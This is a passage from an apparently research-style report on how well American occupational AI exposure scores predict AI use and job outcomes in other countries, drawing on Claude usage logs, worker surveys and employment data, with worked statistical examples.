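The task part would have to leave out questions about computers and email, so that a clerk who writes reports by hand gets the same task score as one who types them. PIAAC covers both tasks and computer use for the same people, so researchers could already try this in the mostly richer countries it includes. For poorer countries, they would need a new survey to ask people directly whether they can use AI at work, including on a phone.

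## Comparing exposure with AI usage logs across countries

Researchers can also test exposure scores against AI companies' logs of user requests, which include requests from countries that have never surveyed workers about their tasks. If people use AI more where American scores are higher, the scores may be valid for prediction abroad, even if they describe foreign jobs poorly.

### From conversations to national figures

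Exposure studies that use AI usage logs mostly rely on the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets about the use of Claude. The datasets have included country breakdowns since September 2025, according to *aieconindex*, a software package for reading them. For its January report, Anthropic (2026) randomly sampled one million conversations from a week in November 2025.

Claude itself reads each conversation and assigns it to an O\*NET task. Every task belongs to an American occupation, so adding up the conversations gives each occupation's share of use. Anthropic works out the country from the user's internet address, after removing traffic from services that hide a user's location. It then calculates:

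> usage index = country's share of Claude conversations ÷ country's share of the working-age population

In Anthropic's September 2025 report, a country's usage index is its share of Claude conversations divided by its share of the working-age population in the countries covered. Israel had the highest index, at 7.0. The United States scored 3.62, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. India's index and its 7.2% share of conversations imply that it had about 27% of the working-age population.

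The index measures a country's use of Claude relative to other countries, so it would not change if use doubled everywhere. It also counts conversations instead of people, so ten heavy users can raise it as much as a hundred occasional ones.

Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the 20 countries with the highest AI use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use by February 2026, up from 45%. Exposure scores cannot explain this rise in concentration, because a country's mix of occupations hardly changes in a few months.

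Microsoft's researchers have done similar work with Copilot conversations. Anthropic reports that these researchers found more use of AI for school in poorer countries and more for leisure in richer ones, which broadly matches the pattern for Claude. Repeating the tests below with Copilot or ChatGPT data would show how much the results depend on who Claude's customers are.

### Delegability and Claude use in 101 countries

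Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño compared the Agent Delegability Index with Claude use per working-age adult in 101 countries and found a correlation of 0.86. Before rating the tasks, they registered a prediction that middle-income countries would use AI less than their share of delegable work implied.

To test this, they standardised both measures, giving each an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and subtracted one from the other:

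> gap = standardised delegability − standardised use

A positive gap means that a country ranks further up the scale on delegability than on use. They then compared the average gap in each income group with the average in high-income countries:

| Income group | Gap relative to high-income countries | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-middle | +0.17 | 0.12 |
| Lower-middle | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Low | −0.81 | 0.24 |

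For the two middle-income groups combined, the gap was 0.06 and statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.27), so Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño report that the data do not support their prediction.

The result does not rule out a moderate lag in upper-middle-income countries, because the 95% interval for that group runs from about −0.07 to +0.41. The gap for low-income countries clearly differs from zero but in the opposite direction, so on this scale their use is not as far behind as their delegability.

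### What remains after accounting for income

Delegability and Claude use both rise with national income, so their correlation of 0.86 is weaker support for using American scores abroad than it looks. Richer countries have more office workers, which raises delegability, and they have better internet access and more people who can pay for a subscription, which raises Claude use. The two measures could therefore be closely correlated even if the scores did not help predict which countries use AI more than their income would suggest.

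The published figures allow a rough correction. Income explains 71% of the variation in delegability, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.843. In Anthropic's September 2025 data, income explains 70.9% of the variation in Claude use, a correlation of 0.842. Holding income fixed gives:

> remaining correlation = (0.86 − 0.843 × 0.842) ÷ √((1 − 0.71) × (1 − 0.709)) ≈ 0.52

Delegability accounts for about 74% of the variation in use (0.86²) and, after controlling for income, about 27% of the variation that remains (0.52²).

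The 0.52 is approximate because its three ingredients come from different sets of countries and use different measures of income. Anthropic also used logarithms of use, which Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño do not mention doing. The answer is sensitive to these differences:

| Assumed correlation of income with both measures | Correlation between delegability and use, income held fixed |
|---|---|
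| 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | 0.26 |

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño could replace this estimate with an exact one by adding income to their own comparison.

A single straight line may also be a poor way to adjust for income. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed Anthropic's data for 114 countries. Across all 114, a 1% higher income went with about 0.69% more use. The figure was 0.76% in the poorest third of countries, 0.44% in the middle third and 0.63% in the richest third.

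The middle group runs from South Africa to Poland, whose income per working-age person is about four times as high. The overall slope implies that a country with Poland's income would use Claude 2.7 times as much as one with South Africa's, while the slope within the middle group implies 1.9 times as much.

Strauss concludes that middle-income countries use more AI than their income predicts. The flatter slope does not establish this, because it describes how use changes with income within the group. The whole group could still be above or below the predicted level. The flatter slope does matter for the corrected correlation, since part of the effect of income may remain in the 0.52.

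American states provide a useful comparison because the occupation scores describe American jobs. Income explains less than half of the variation in Claude use between states. Anthropic found that the share of workers in computer and mathematical occupations explains nearly two-thirds, and that use is also higher in states whose mix of occupations more closely resembles the mix of work people use Claude for. This makes it plausible that some of the remaining 0.52 reflects a real effect of occupations. But programmers are among Claude's main customers, so their effect on use may be much larger than that of other exposed workers.

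### Why a high national correlation can hide large errors

The delegation index varies between countries almost only because their mix of jobs varies. Its correlation with use therefore mainly shows that countries with more office workers tend to use Claude more. Even a precise correlation with income held fixed would not establish that American scores describe work in other countries.

An invented example shows how little the correlation reveals about errors in the scores:

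| Country | Exposure from American scores | Exposure from local scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 8% |
| B | 30% | 18% |
| C | 40% | 32% |
| D | 50% | 50% |

American scores overstate exposure in country A by two and a half times, but the two columns have a correlation of 0.99, so usage data that matched one column well would also match the other well. The worker surveys found this kind of error, with American scores furthest from local ones in poorer countries.

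A more useful test would hold income fixed and compare three predictors of Claude use: the American score applied unchanged, a locally adjusted score such as the recalculated AIOE, and the share of white-collar workers. National exposure follows the white-collar share so closely that this share alone might predict use almost as well as a full index.

If the locally adjusted score predicted Claude use better than the American one, that would be evidence that task differences between countries matter. Researchers would also need to hold computer use fixed, because computer use raises the adjusted scores and makes Claude easier to use.

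### Why standardised scores cannot show a shortfall in use

The failed prediction of a middle-income lag could easily lead a reader to conclude that these countries use as much AI as their jobs allow. Standardised scores cannot show this, because they remove the average and the spread of each measure and keep only a country's position relative to the others. Three invented countries show the problem:

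| Country | Delegable work | Usage index | Standardised score on both measures | Use per 10 points of delegable work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer | 50% | 3.0 | +1 | 0.60 |
| Middle | 35% | 1.6 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Poorer | 20% | 0.2 | −1 | 0.10 |

The standardised gap is zero in all three countries. But for the same amount of delegable work, the poorest country uses Claude a sixth as much as the richest, and the middle country uses it about three-quarters as much as the richest.

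India and the United States differ more in AI usage than in exposure. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño estimate that 27.8% of work in India is delegable, a little over half the American share of 51.9%. But India's usage index in September 2025 was 0.27, about a thirteenth of the American 3.62. For each percentage point of delegable work, India's usage index was about a seventh of the American level.

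This comparison cannot identify the cause. Indian workers may lack internet access or money for a subscription, prefer another company's product, or do work that is harder to delegate to AI than the American scores suggest. Only the last would be an error in the transferred score.

Standardisation may also explain the surprising result for low-income countries. The usage index cannot fall below zero, and most countries score below 1, while a few score 4 or more. On such a wide scale, a fall from 0.36 to 0.18 hardly changes the standardised score, even though use has halved. Delegability scores don't cluster near zero in the same way, so a poor country can be far below average on delegability but only moderately below average on use. Taking logarithms of use would give every halving the same weight and could shrink or reverse the −0.81 gap.

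### Whether the same occupations lead in each country

National totals are a poor test of transfer because countries differ in many other ways, such as income, subscription prices and the general popularity of Claude. Comparing occupations within each country would be a stronger test, because these differences would affect all of its occupations and so matter much less. If American rankings transfer, then within Ghana, Brazil or Poland, workers in high-scoring occupations should use AI more than other workers.

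The test needs a measure of use per worker:

> relative use in an occupation = its share of the country's work conversations ÷ its share of the country's employment

Comparing countries requires dividing each occupation's share of AI conversations by its share of employment. In the United States, computer and mathematical occupations make up about 4% of employment. If they account for 35% of work conversations, their use per worker is about 9 times the national average (35 ÷ 4). In a country where they account for the same 35% of conversations but only 0.5% of employment, it is 70 times the average.

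Researchers could then calculate the rank correlation between relative use and the American scores in each country. If the correlation were about as high in Ghana as in the United States, the ranking would transfer well as a predictor. They could also check whether local scores better predict how relative use differs between countries. For example, local data suggest that professionals' exposure falls more than clerks' as countries get poorer, so professionals' use should fall relative to clerks' use.

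Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño published a less demanding result, a correlation of 0.69 between delegability and observed Claude use across occupations. Delegability therefore predicts use only moderately well, and it correlates much more strongly with the Eloundou measure. The usage data come from an early 2025 study, before Anthropic published country breakdowns. Because the data pool users from different countries, the correlation cannot show whether the relationship is weaker outside the United States.

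Anthropic's September 2025 report comes closer, because it breaks down each country's conversations by broad American occupation group. Software development was the most common use across countries. When Anthropic compared countries with different levels of use, most groups' shares changed little:

| Occupation group | Change in share of conversations for each extra point on the usage index | Statistically clear? |
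|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.45 percentage points | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 0.36 | No (p = 0.15) |
| Educational instruction and library | 0.08 | No (p = 0.86) |

Anthropic suggests that use shifts away from programming as adoption grows, but the change in computing's share was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). The shares are broadly similar across countries, which mildly supports applying the American ranking elsewhere. However, they cover all conversations, including personal ones, and Anthropic did not divide them by local employment.

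Some countries also use Claude in distinctive ways. Requests for legal help and document drafting were five times as common in Brazil as worldwide, and several kinds of software request were more than twice as common in India. Anthropic attributes the difference in Brazil to the early adoption of AI in its courts, and the difference in India to its large information technology industry. The Brazilian result could mean that lawyers there use Claude unusually often, that other people ask it legal questions, or both.

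The country data are detailed enough for a rough version of the stronger test on broad occupation groups, but not on most individual tasks. To protect privacy, Anthropic removes any combination of country and task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five users. The most common task worldwide, correcting errors in software, accounts for about 6% of conversations. If it had the same share in a country with 200 sampled conversations, the minimum for Anthropic's own country comparisons, it would be removed because it would appear only about 12 times.

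Larger samples help, but only for fairly common tasks. Denmark had about 2,300 conversations in the September 2025 sample, so a task would need about 0.65% of the country's total to reach 15 conversations. Rare tasks would be visible only in countries with many users, most of which are rich or very large. This may be one reason the *Global Automation Atlas* found only a very weak link between its labels for individual tasks and Claude use.

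### What the logs leave out

The country figures describe users of Claude's consumer app, who may differ from other AI users. Computing tasks accounted for about a third of the app's conversations in November 2025, far above programmers' share of any country's workforce. Usage logs from a company that appealed more to students or shopkeepers could produce different rankings of both countries and occupations.

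The figures also leave out use by businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software. In November 2025, 74% of that use was for work, compared with 46% of conversations in the app, and it was more often automated. Anthropic reports that coding is moving from the app to this direct connection. If programmers in one country move sooner than those in another, their country's use will appear to fall even if they use Claude more than before.

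The data exclude China, as Strauss notes, and several other countries where Claude is unavailable. Removing traffic from services that hide users' locations makes the remaining figures more accurate but may exclude people who use those services to reach Claude from these countries. Totals for small countries can also be misleading. For example, Anthropic dropped the Seychelles from its January analysis because much of the traffic there was abusive.

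In November 2025, 35% of the app's conversations were personal and 19% were for coursework, so more than half were not for a job. Coursework makes up a larger share of conversations in poorer countries, so comparing total use probably understates the gap in work use between rich and poor countries. For example, if work made up 50% of conversations in a rich country and 35% in a poor one, a fivefold difference in total use would mean about a sevenfold difference in work use.

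The purpose of conversations also changes with the calendar. Coursework fell from 19% of conversations in November to 12% in February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. The share of personal conversations rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, according to Anthropic's June report (2026). A one-week sample can therefore make two countries look different only because their school holidays fall at different times.

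Even conversations about work do not reliably show the user's occupation. Anthropic says in the June report that it cannot conclusively identify users' jobs, and its survey of users suggests that they often use Claude for tasks outside their own occupation. A shop owner who asks Claude to fix a website adds to the total for web developers. This matters more where many people run small businesses and do jobs that a larger firm would give to a specialist. The data would then understate use by shopkeepers and overstate use by developers.

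The occupational figures also depend on O\*NET, the source of the American scores they are meant to test. Claude has to match a Kenyan trader's request to a task on the American list, even if none describes the trader's work well. Exposure scores and usage logs can therefore agree partly because both divide work into American tasks. Yu warns of a similar problem when two exposure measures share O\*NET. The test of the delegation index also compared ratings by Anthropic's models with usage of Anthropic's own product, which Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño acknowledge could raise the correlation.

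Outside researchers usually cannot reclassify the conversations, because a few companies hold the data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data and the groups analysed the combined results. Researchers could use a similar arrangement to test transfer by asking the company to classify Polish conversations twice, once with O\*NET and once with Poland's own task list, and checking whether the American scores predict use equally well under both.

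## Comparing exposure with worker surveys and job outcomes

AI companies' usage logs exclude people who don't use AI and rarely identify a user's job. Surveys can include non-users and record occupations, so they test more directly whether workers in high-scoring occupations use AI more. Employment records show whether those occupations gain or lose jobs. Both tests require comparison with an American benchmark.

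### How well the scores predict AI use in the United States

For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 American adults online in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They identified each worker's occupation, listed its ten most important O\*NET work activities, and asked which of these the worker regularly did and which AI helped with. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

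Some exposure scores predict which occupations use AI much better than others:

| Exposure score | Correlation with AI use across occupations | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| AIOE | 0.73 | 53% |
| Eloundou measure, full credit for extra software (ζ) | 0.70 | 50% |
| Eloundou measure, half credit (β) | 0.63 | 40% |
| Webb's 2020 index, based on AI patents | 0.48 | 23% |
| Eloundou measure, no credit (α) | 0.21 | 4.5% |
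| Suitability for machine learning, 2018 | 0.08 | 1% |

α's correlation is no higher than 0.2 in the United States, so finding a correlation of 0.2 in another country would not show that it transfers badly. The machine-learning score in the last row, the kind that Carbonero and colleagues transferred to Lao PDR and Viet Nam, barely predicts who uses generative AI, even in the United States.

Sampling noise explains little of the gap between 0.73 and a perfect correlation. Occupations' rates of AI use in different rounds have a correlation of about 0.82, which implies this reliability for the four rounds combined:

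> 4 × 0.82 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.82) ≈ 0.95

Dividing 0.73 by the square root of 0.95 raises it only to 0.75. The correction would be larger for occupations with few respondents or for a smaller survey in another country.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) uses the same survey for 141 occupations. AI use has a correlation of 0.73 with ζ and 0.70 with a version of the Felten index that covers only language modelling. The paper's own index rates O\*NET tasks for four stages of AI, from older machine learning to agents. The score for agents has a correlation of only 0.57 with AI use, but increases in the score between stages have correlations of 0.71 to 0.77. These results don't independently confirm the benchmark, because the data on AI use are the same.

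The scores are much worse at predicting which individuals use AI. Bick and colleagues found that a worker's occupation explains under 18% of the variation between individuals, while ζ explains 8% and the AIOE 9%. About 60% of workers are in occupations where fewer than half of workers use AI. Differences between tasks explain 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for a given task. Adding each worker's general tendency to use AI raises this to 44%. No occupational score can capture that tendency, which may differ between countries because of factors such as training or employers' rules.

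### Where the scores are wrong about American workers

The largest errors follow a pattern that matters for other countries. Bick and colleagues used ζ to predict each occupation's AI use and compared the prediction with what workers reported:

| Occupation | Predicted use | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
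| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Data entry keyers | 56% | 27% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

Clerical workers use AI far less than their exposure implies. Bick and colleagues suggest that confidentiality rules, standardised procedures and weak incentives hold them back, while people with more autonomy can experiment. The result for construction equipment operators is less trustworthy, because the analysis includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents. At that sample size, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

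In poorer countries, local task data suggested that American scores need less correction for clerks than for professionals. But the American survey shows that even an accurate description of clerical work can predict AI use poorly. So if a survey in Ghana found that few secretaries use AI, that alone wouldn't show that their work differs from that of American secretaries.

### Why the survey and the usage logs disagree

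Bick and colleagues also compared how AI-assisted work was spread across tasks in their survey and in published data from three AI products. The survey correlation was 0.34 for Claude, 0.11 for ChatGPT and 0.10 for Copilot. Correlations between the products were also weak, ranging from 0.08 to 0.38.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from classifying conversations without knowing the user's job. An O\*NET task usually combines an activity with a purpose. When an economics professor asks for help analysing data, the matching task is researching a topic, but a classifier that sees only the conversation may choose "analyze data", which O\*NET doesn't list for economics professors. Editing documents accounts for over 15% of ChatGPT use, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists it. The ten most common tasks make up 46–61% of use in the logs and 22% in the survey.

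Even perfect classification wouldn't turn conversation counts into rates of use, because a task's share of conversations depends on three things:

> share of conversations ∝ task's share of all work × share of its workers who use AI × conversations needed each time

Suppose 40% of workers use AI for each of two tasks. The first makes up 10% of work and takes one conversation each time, while the second makes up 5% and takes ten. The second task then generates five times as many conversations, even though workers are equally likely to use AI for either.

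This weakens any test that ranks a country's occupations by their share of Claude conversations. Comparing the same task in different countries is safer, provided the classifier makes similar mistakes in each. The survey has limits too, because it covers only ten activities per occupation and respondents may not notice AI built into other software.

### Surveys of AI use in Europe

The widest test outside the United States uses the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which is based on face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries. *From Exposure to Adoption* reports that 12% of them used AI at work, with national shares ranging from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. Use rose from 1.5% in the least exposed fifth of the workforce to almost 25% in the most exposed fifth.

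The paper's main scores come from PIAAC's task questions, and each two-digit occupation has the same score in all 35 countries. As a check, replacing them with the American, human-rated Eloundou scores, converted to two-digit ISCO-08, gave the same pattern, though the Eloundou scores predicted AI use slightly less precisely. This is good evidence that an imported score can predict AI use in Europe, at least between broad occupations.

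The published figures also allow a rough comparison with the American benchmark. An increase of one standard deviation in the main exposure score goes with a 10.1-point higher probability of using AI, and the standard deviation of AI use is 0.32:

> share of variation between individuals explained ≈ (0.101 ÷ 0.32)² ≈ 0.10

This is close to the 8–9% for individual workers in the United States. The comparison is rough, because the European estimate accounts for workers' age, sex and country and uses broader occupational categories. But it does not suggest that exposure predicts individual use much less well in Europe.

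Accounting for education, seniority and computer use reduces the European relationship by about a third, from 10.1 points to 6.6. Exposure also predicts use more strongly among graduates, people whose jobs involve more abstract tasks and employees with more say in decisions at work. Across countries, the relationship is stronger where more people regularly use computers and receive training. We should therefore expect a weaker relationship in poorer countries even if the scores described their jobs perfectly.

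In Romania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Kosovo, exposure had no statistically significant relationship with AI use. Low adoption could produce this result even if the exposure score is accurate. The survey averaged about 1,000 interviews per country, so a 3% adoption rate means roughly 30 AI users, spread over dozens of occupations. Even if all 30 were in the most exposed fifth of workers, only 15% of that group would use AI.

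Exposure scores seem to explain AI use much less well in Germany than in the United States. In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) used a representative survey of German employees linked to administrative records and found that exposure alone explained 14% of the variation in AI use between occupations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.37. The best American scores explain about half of the variation in the United States.

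Transfer error is only one possible reason for the gap. The German data are from 2024, when fewer people used AI at work than in the American survey rounds. The choice of score also matters a great deal, as the American results for α and ζ show. A fair comparison would use the same score, the same year and similarly detailed occupations in both countries.

Lindenlaub and colleagues argue that exposure leaves out whether AI is worth using. Their index also includes workers' productivity relative to their pay and the cost of using AI for each task. It explains almost 60% of the variation in AI use between German occupations. But they inferred the costs partly from which workers already used AI, which gave the index an advantage in explaining that use. Testing it in another country, with the German cost estimates unchanged, would show how much of the improvement over exposure alone is real.

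Denmark has two kinds of survey. Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026), in *Who Adopts AI?*, combined about 4,200 responses from firms in 2023 and 2024 with a smaller survey of individuals, and linked both to national registers. The individuals reported whether anyone at their workplace used AI, which is a weaker measure than their own use. The results cover only six broad occupation groups:

| Occupation group | Report AI use at their workplace |
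|---|---|
| Managers | 53% |
| Professionals | 42% |
| Clerical and administrative workers | 34% |
| Production workers | 24% |
| Skilled trades | 24% |
| Sales and service workers | 23% |

Clerical workers again come below professionals, but managers may simply know more about what their firms use.

The registers record each firm's detailed mix of occupations, so Pulito and colleagues could also test which exposure scores predict AI adoption by firms. The AIOE predicted adoption better than the Eloundou measure, whereas the two perform about equally well in the American worker survey. This difference probably has more to do with which technologies count as AI than with Denmark itself. The main Danish definition includes machine learning, image recognition and voice recognition, which the AIOE covers but the Eloundou measure does not, because it measures exposure to language models.

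These European surveys provide no evidence about Japan, South Korea or low-income countries. A survey in a low-income country would need enough AI users to compare occupations, which could require a much larger sample than in Europe.

### Employment in exposed American occupations

The best-known evidence that exposure predicts job losses is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which followed millions of American workers through September 2025 using records from ADP, a payroll software company. Among people aged 22–25, employment in highly exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after accounting for shocks that affected whole firms. The number of workers that age in the most exposed occupations fell by 6%, so much of the 16% reflects growth in other jobs. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held up, and pay changed little.

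Employment of young people declined in occupations where people mainly use Claude to automate work and grew in those where people mostly use it for assistance. Two countries could therefore have the same exposure scores but different job outcomes if their employers use AI differently.

More recent data show a similar pattern by age. Dominski and colleagues compared the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2023 in the main US labour force survey. An occupation lost about 8% of its workers under 30, relative to other occupations, for each standard deviation by which its exposure had increased. They found no such pattern in the years before generative AI. Total employment fell by a statistically insignificant 1.9% (95% interval from −4.7% to +1.0%).

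Most of the decline among young workers was in office and customer service jobs, and technical occupations contributed little. This is surprising because, in the worker survey, clerical and customer service staff use AI much less than predicted. One explanation is that an employer can install software that answers customers directly and then need fewer staff, even if the remaining staff never use AI themselves. Low use among workers therefore doesn't prove that an exposure score will fail to predict job losses.

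Researchers still dispute the American benchmark for job outcomes. Some argue that the decline began before ChatGPT or reflects the growth of remote work. When Dominski and colleagues accounted for both the level of remote work and the change in it, their estimate for young workers fell by up to about half.

### Job outcomes in other countries

Danish results seem to contradict the American ones. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues contrast a 13% fall in junior hiring at American firms that adopted AI with effects of under 1% in Denmark. The most prominent Danish study, by Humlum and Vestergaard, covers 11 highly exposed occupations. According to *From Exposure to Adoption*, they found that AI users reorganised their work more often than non-users, but found no effect on earnings or hours.

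However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young people in more and less exposed American occupations, while the Danish survey compared AI users with non-users in occupations that were all exposed. The Danish survey therefore tests how using AI affects a worker's job, and can't show whether exposure scores identify the occupations that change. Neither study found much effect on pay.

Nordic studies of young workers are a better comparison. Dominski and colleagues cite three that use administrative records and find little effect. Unlike the Danish survey of AI users, these results suggest that the American decline among young workers hasn't spread everywhere.

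In the 35-country European survey, about 24% of workers said that technology had removed some of their tasks, and 34% said it had created new ones. *From Exposure to Adoption* compared broad occupations within and between countries and found no clear effect of AI use on the removal or creation of tasks. Most of the interviews took place less than two years after ChatGPT's release, so the survey may have been too early to detect one.

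Some evidence from a middle-income country comes from China, where del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that vacancies shifted towards skills such as creativity and problem-solving and away from documentation and design. A Chinese study described in Caixin Global's *How AI Is Easing China's Worker Job Mismatch* (2025) found that highly exposed occupations attracted fewer overqualified applicants after ChatGPT's release. Applications for AI-related jobs rose sharply, and employers responded to a smaller share of them.

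These results suggest that exposed work in China changed, but they don't validate American scores. To validate them, a study would have to compare how well American and local scores predict the same vacancies.

### What a null result abroad could mean

An American score can predict job losses abroad only if it describes local exposure, exposure leads to AI use, and AI use reduces employment. In a simplified form:

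> employment effect of one unit of US score = change in local exposure × resulting change in AI use × effect of AI use on employment

This invented example shows how a failure at any point can produce the same weak result:

| Situation | Local exposure per unit of US score | AI use per unit of exposure | Employment effect of AI use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.8 | 0.5 | −20% | −8% |
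| Country with different tasks | 0.2 | 0.5 | −20% | −2% |
| Country with slow adoption | 0.8 | 0.125 | −20% | −2% |
| Country with different institutions | 0.8 | 0.5 | −5% | −2% |

A study with a wide margin of error could report each of the three −2% results as no effect. The exposure score transfers badly only to the country with different tasks. In the country with slow adoption, job losses may come later. In the country with different institutions, employers may retrain staff or negotiate changes with unions, or demand for the service may grow as it becomes cheaper.

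Slow adoption is unlikely to explain the null result in Denmark, where 42% of firms used AI in 2025, the highest share in the European Union, according to Eurostat figures that Pulito and colleagues cite. Poor transfer of the American scores is also an unlikely explanation, because exposure in Scandinavia is high when measured with local task data. Institutions, the way employers use AI, or a mistaken interpretation of the American decline are more plausible explanations. The Danish result is therefore weak evidence against using American scores there.

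In a low-income country, all three links could be weak. Researchers would have to measure each one separately, using local task data, a survey of AI use and employment records that follow users and non-users. They would need the same measurements if they found job losses in exposed occupations, because office workers can also lose jobs to high interest rates or cuts in public spending.

### Exposure through foreign clients

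A country can also lose work to AI that nobody there uses. The 39% fall in outsourced service positions that Gmyrek and colleagues cite comes from a 2025 study of an online freelance marketplace. Betai and Chen (2026) give newer results from this research in *Automation without Borders*. About 91% of the marketplace's transactions cross a border.

Betai and Chen had a GPT model rate how well AI could perform the tasks behind each of more than 2,700 skills, with 100 ratings per skill. They then compared more and less exposed skills before and after ChatGPT's release, using data from January 2022 to December 2024. For developing countries, the number of contracts fell by 34% and the number of active workers by 35% at average exposure. They found no such effect for developed countries.

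The 34% and the earlier 39% may differ partly because of units. The later estimate for contracts is −0.608 for a skill that AI can do completely, and average exposure is about 0.65:

> −0.608 × 0.65 ≈ −0.40 in logarithms, which is a fall of about 33%

Reading the logarithm as a percentage would give a fall of about 40%. The same mistake could explain why Betai and Chen give both 43% and 53% for the fall in the value of contracts, since their estimate converts to about 41%.

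Both the 34% and the 39% are relative to a hypothetical skill with no exposure, so they don't mean that the whole marketplace shrank by a third. If clients moved their spending from exposed skills to less exposed ones, that would also widen the gap. But researchers at Imperial College London also found that freelance postings fell by 30% for writing and 20% for coding.

Freelancers who stayed in the marketplace did better than these figures indicate. At average exposure they completed 37% fewer jobs, but each job was worth 41% more, and the net change in their earnings was not statistically significant. The most successful 1% of workers increased their share of jobs and earnings by 17–20 percentage points. An average for the occupation would not show the difference between freelancers who stayed and those who left.

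An index weighted by domestic employment includes these workers but can't show that their jobs depend on AI use in another country. Adjusting it for local internet access or local AI adoption could make the error worse, since the client's access is what matters. A separate measure would need information about clients:

> exposure through foreign clients = Σ over occupations (employment share × share of output sold abroad × exposure score × AI use among foreign clients)

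Employment shares can also understate an exposed industry's importance to the economy. Betai and Chen report that outsourced business services employ 1.3 million people in the Philippines and produce 7–11% of its GDP. Suppose a similar industry employs 3% of a country's workers, produces 9% of its GDP and has an exposure score of 0.8. It would add 2.4 percentage points to national exposure weighted by employment, but 7.2 points to exposure weighted by output.

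American task descriptions may be more accurate for this work than for most other jobs in poorer countries. A call-centre agent in Manila who serves American customers probably does much the same tasks as an agent in Ohio, using similar software. Job losses may come more slowly than on a freelance marketplace, though, because a bank with a long call-centre contract can't reduce its orders from one week to the next.

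## What the errors do to international policy

American exposure scores may describe the work of a call-centre agent in Manila fairly well but that of an accountant in Accra badly. International organisations usually combine both kinds of worker into one percentage for each group of countries. Whether the errors matter depends on what that percentage measures and how a government uses it.

### Four sets of headline figures

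An early and widely quoted set came from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in January 2024, when Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues published *Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*. The table compares it with three later sets:

| Estimate | What it counts | High income | Upper-middle | Lower-middle | Low income | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, 2024 | Jobs | 60% | 40% (all emerging markets) | – | 26% | 2.3 |
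| ILO, 2025 | Jobs | 34% | 25% | 20% | 11% | 3.1 |
| ILO working paper, March 2026 | Jobs | about 32% | – | – | about 15% | 2.1 |
| Agent Delegability Index, October 2026 | Tasks, weighted by importance and frequency | 48.7% | 35.0% | 28.3% | 22.5% | 2.2 |

All four show more exposure in richer countries, but the IMF's 60% for rich countries in 2024 and the ILO's 34% in 2025 don't show a decline, because the two measured exposure differently. The IMF used the AIOE, which covers many kinds of AI, and counted an occupation as exposed if it scored above the median, so half of all occupations were exposed by design. The ILO rated only generative AI and used fixed cutoffs. The IMF also grouped countries differently from the other three.

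The delegability figures do not count jobs at all. In an invented economy, 30% of workers have office jobs in which AI can do 60% of the tasks, and 70% have manual jobs in which it can do 20%. A job counts as exposed if AI can do at least half of its tasks:

| Situation | Share of jobs exposed | Share of tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 30% | 32% |
| Manual score rises from 20% to 40% | 30% | 46% |
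| Office score falls from 60% to 45% | 0% | 27.5% |

The two measures start close together, but one can change greatly while the other hardly moves.

The two ILO estimates should be the most comparable, because both use the ILO–NASK scores and the same cutoffs. They still differ by 4 percentage points for low-income countries, and the ratio between rich and poor countries is 3.1 in one and 2.1 in the other. The difference must come from the employment data, the choice of countries or the method of averaging across them. The 2025 figures come from the ILO's global employment model. For *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek and colleagues instead combined surveys with figures borrowed from similar countries. Their 135 countries cover about 82% of employment in the low-income group but only 31% in the upper-middle-income group, largely because China is missing.

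### When the error grows as income falls

Local task data suggest that American scores overstate exposure most in poorer countries. In its simplest form, this error is a straight line:

> exported exposure = local exposure + *a* − *c* × log income

The overstatement is *a* − *c* × log income, and a positive *c* means that it shrinks as countries get richer. Subtracting a poor country's exposure from a rich one's removes *a* and leaves:

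> true gap = exported gap + *c* × difference in log income

Suppose *c* is 2 percentage points per log point of income, and one country is ten times as rich as the other, a difference of 2.3 log points. If the gap in exposure is 15 percentage points using exported scores, the true gap is 15 + 2 × 2.3 = 19.6 points. The slope from a regression of exposure on log income is also too low, by exactly *c*.

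The bias goes the other way when economists use exposure to explain something else, such as AI use. Exported scores squeeze countries together, so a given difference in AI use appears to result from a smaller difference in exposure:

> estimated effect of exposure = true effect × (true gap ÷ exported gap)

The recalculated AIOE gives a rough idea of the size of the error. The exposure gap between the least developed countries in the sample and the United States was about 0.5 standard deviations with American scores and 0.8 with local ones, so the effect estimated from American scores would be about 1.6 times the true effect. If AI use differed by 8 percentage points and exposure were the only cause, the true effect would be 10 points per standard deviation, but the American scores would give 16. An economist who used that estimate to forecast the effect of a rise in exposure of 0.2 standard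 deviations would predict a 3.2-point increase in AI use instead of 2.

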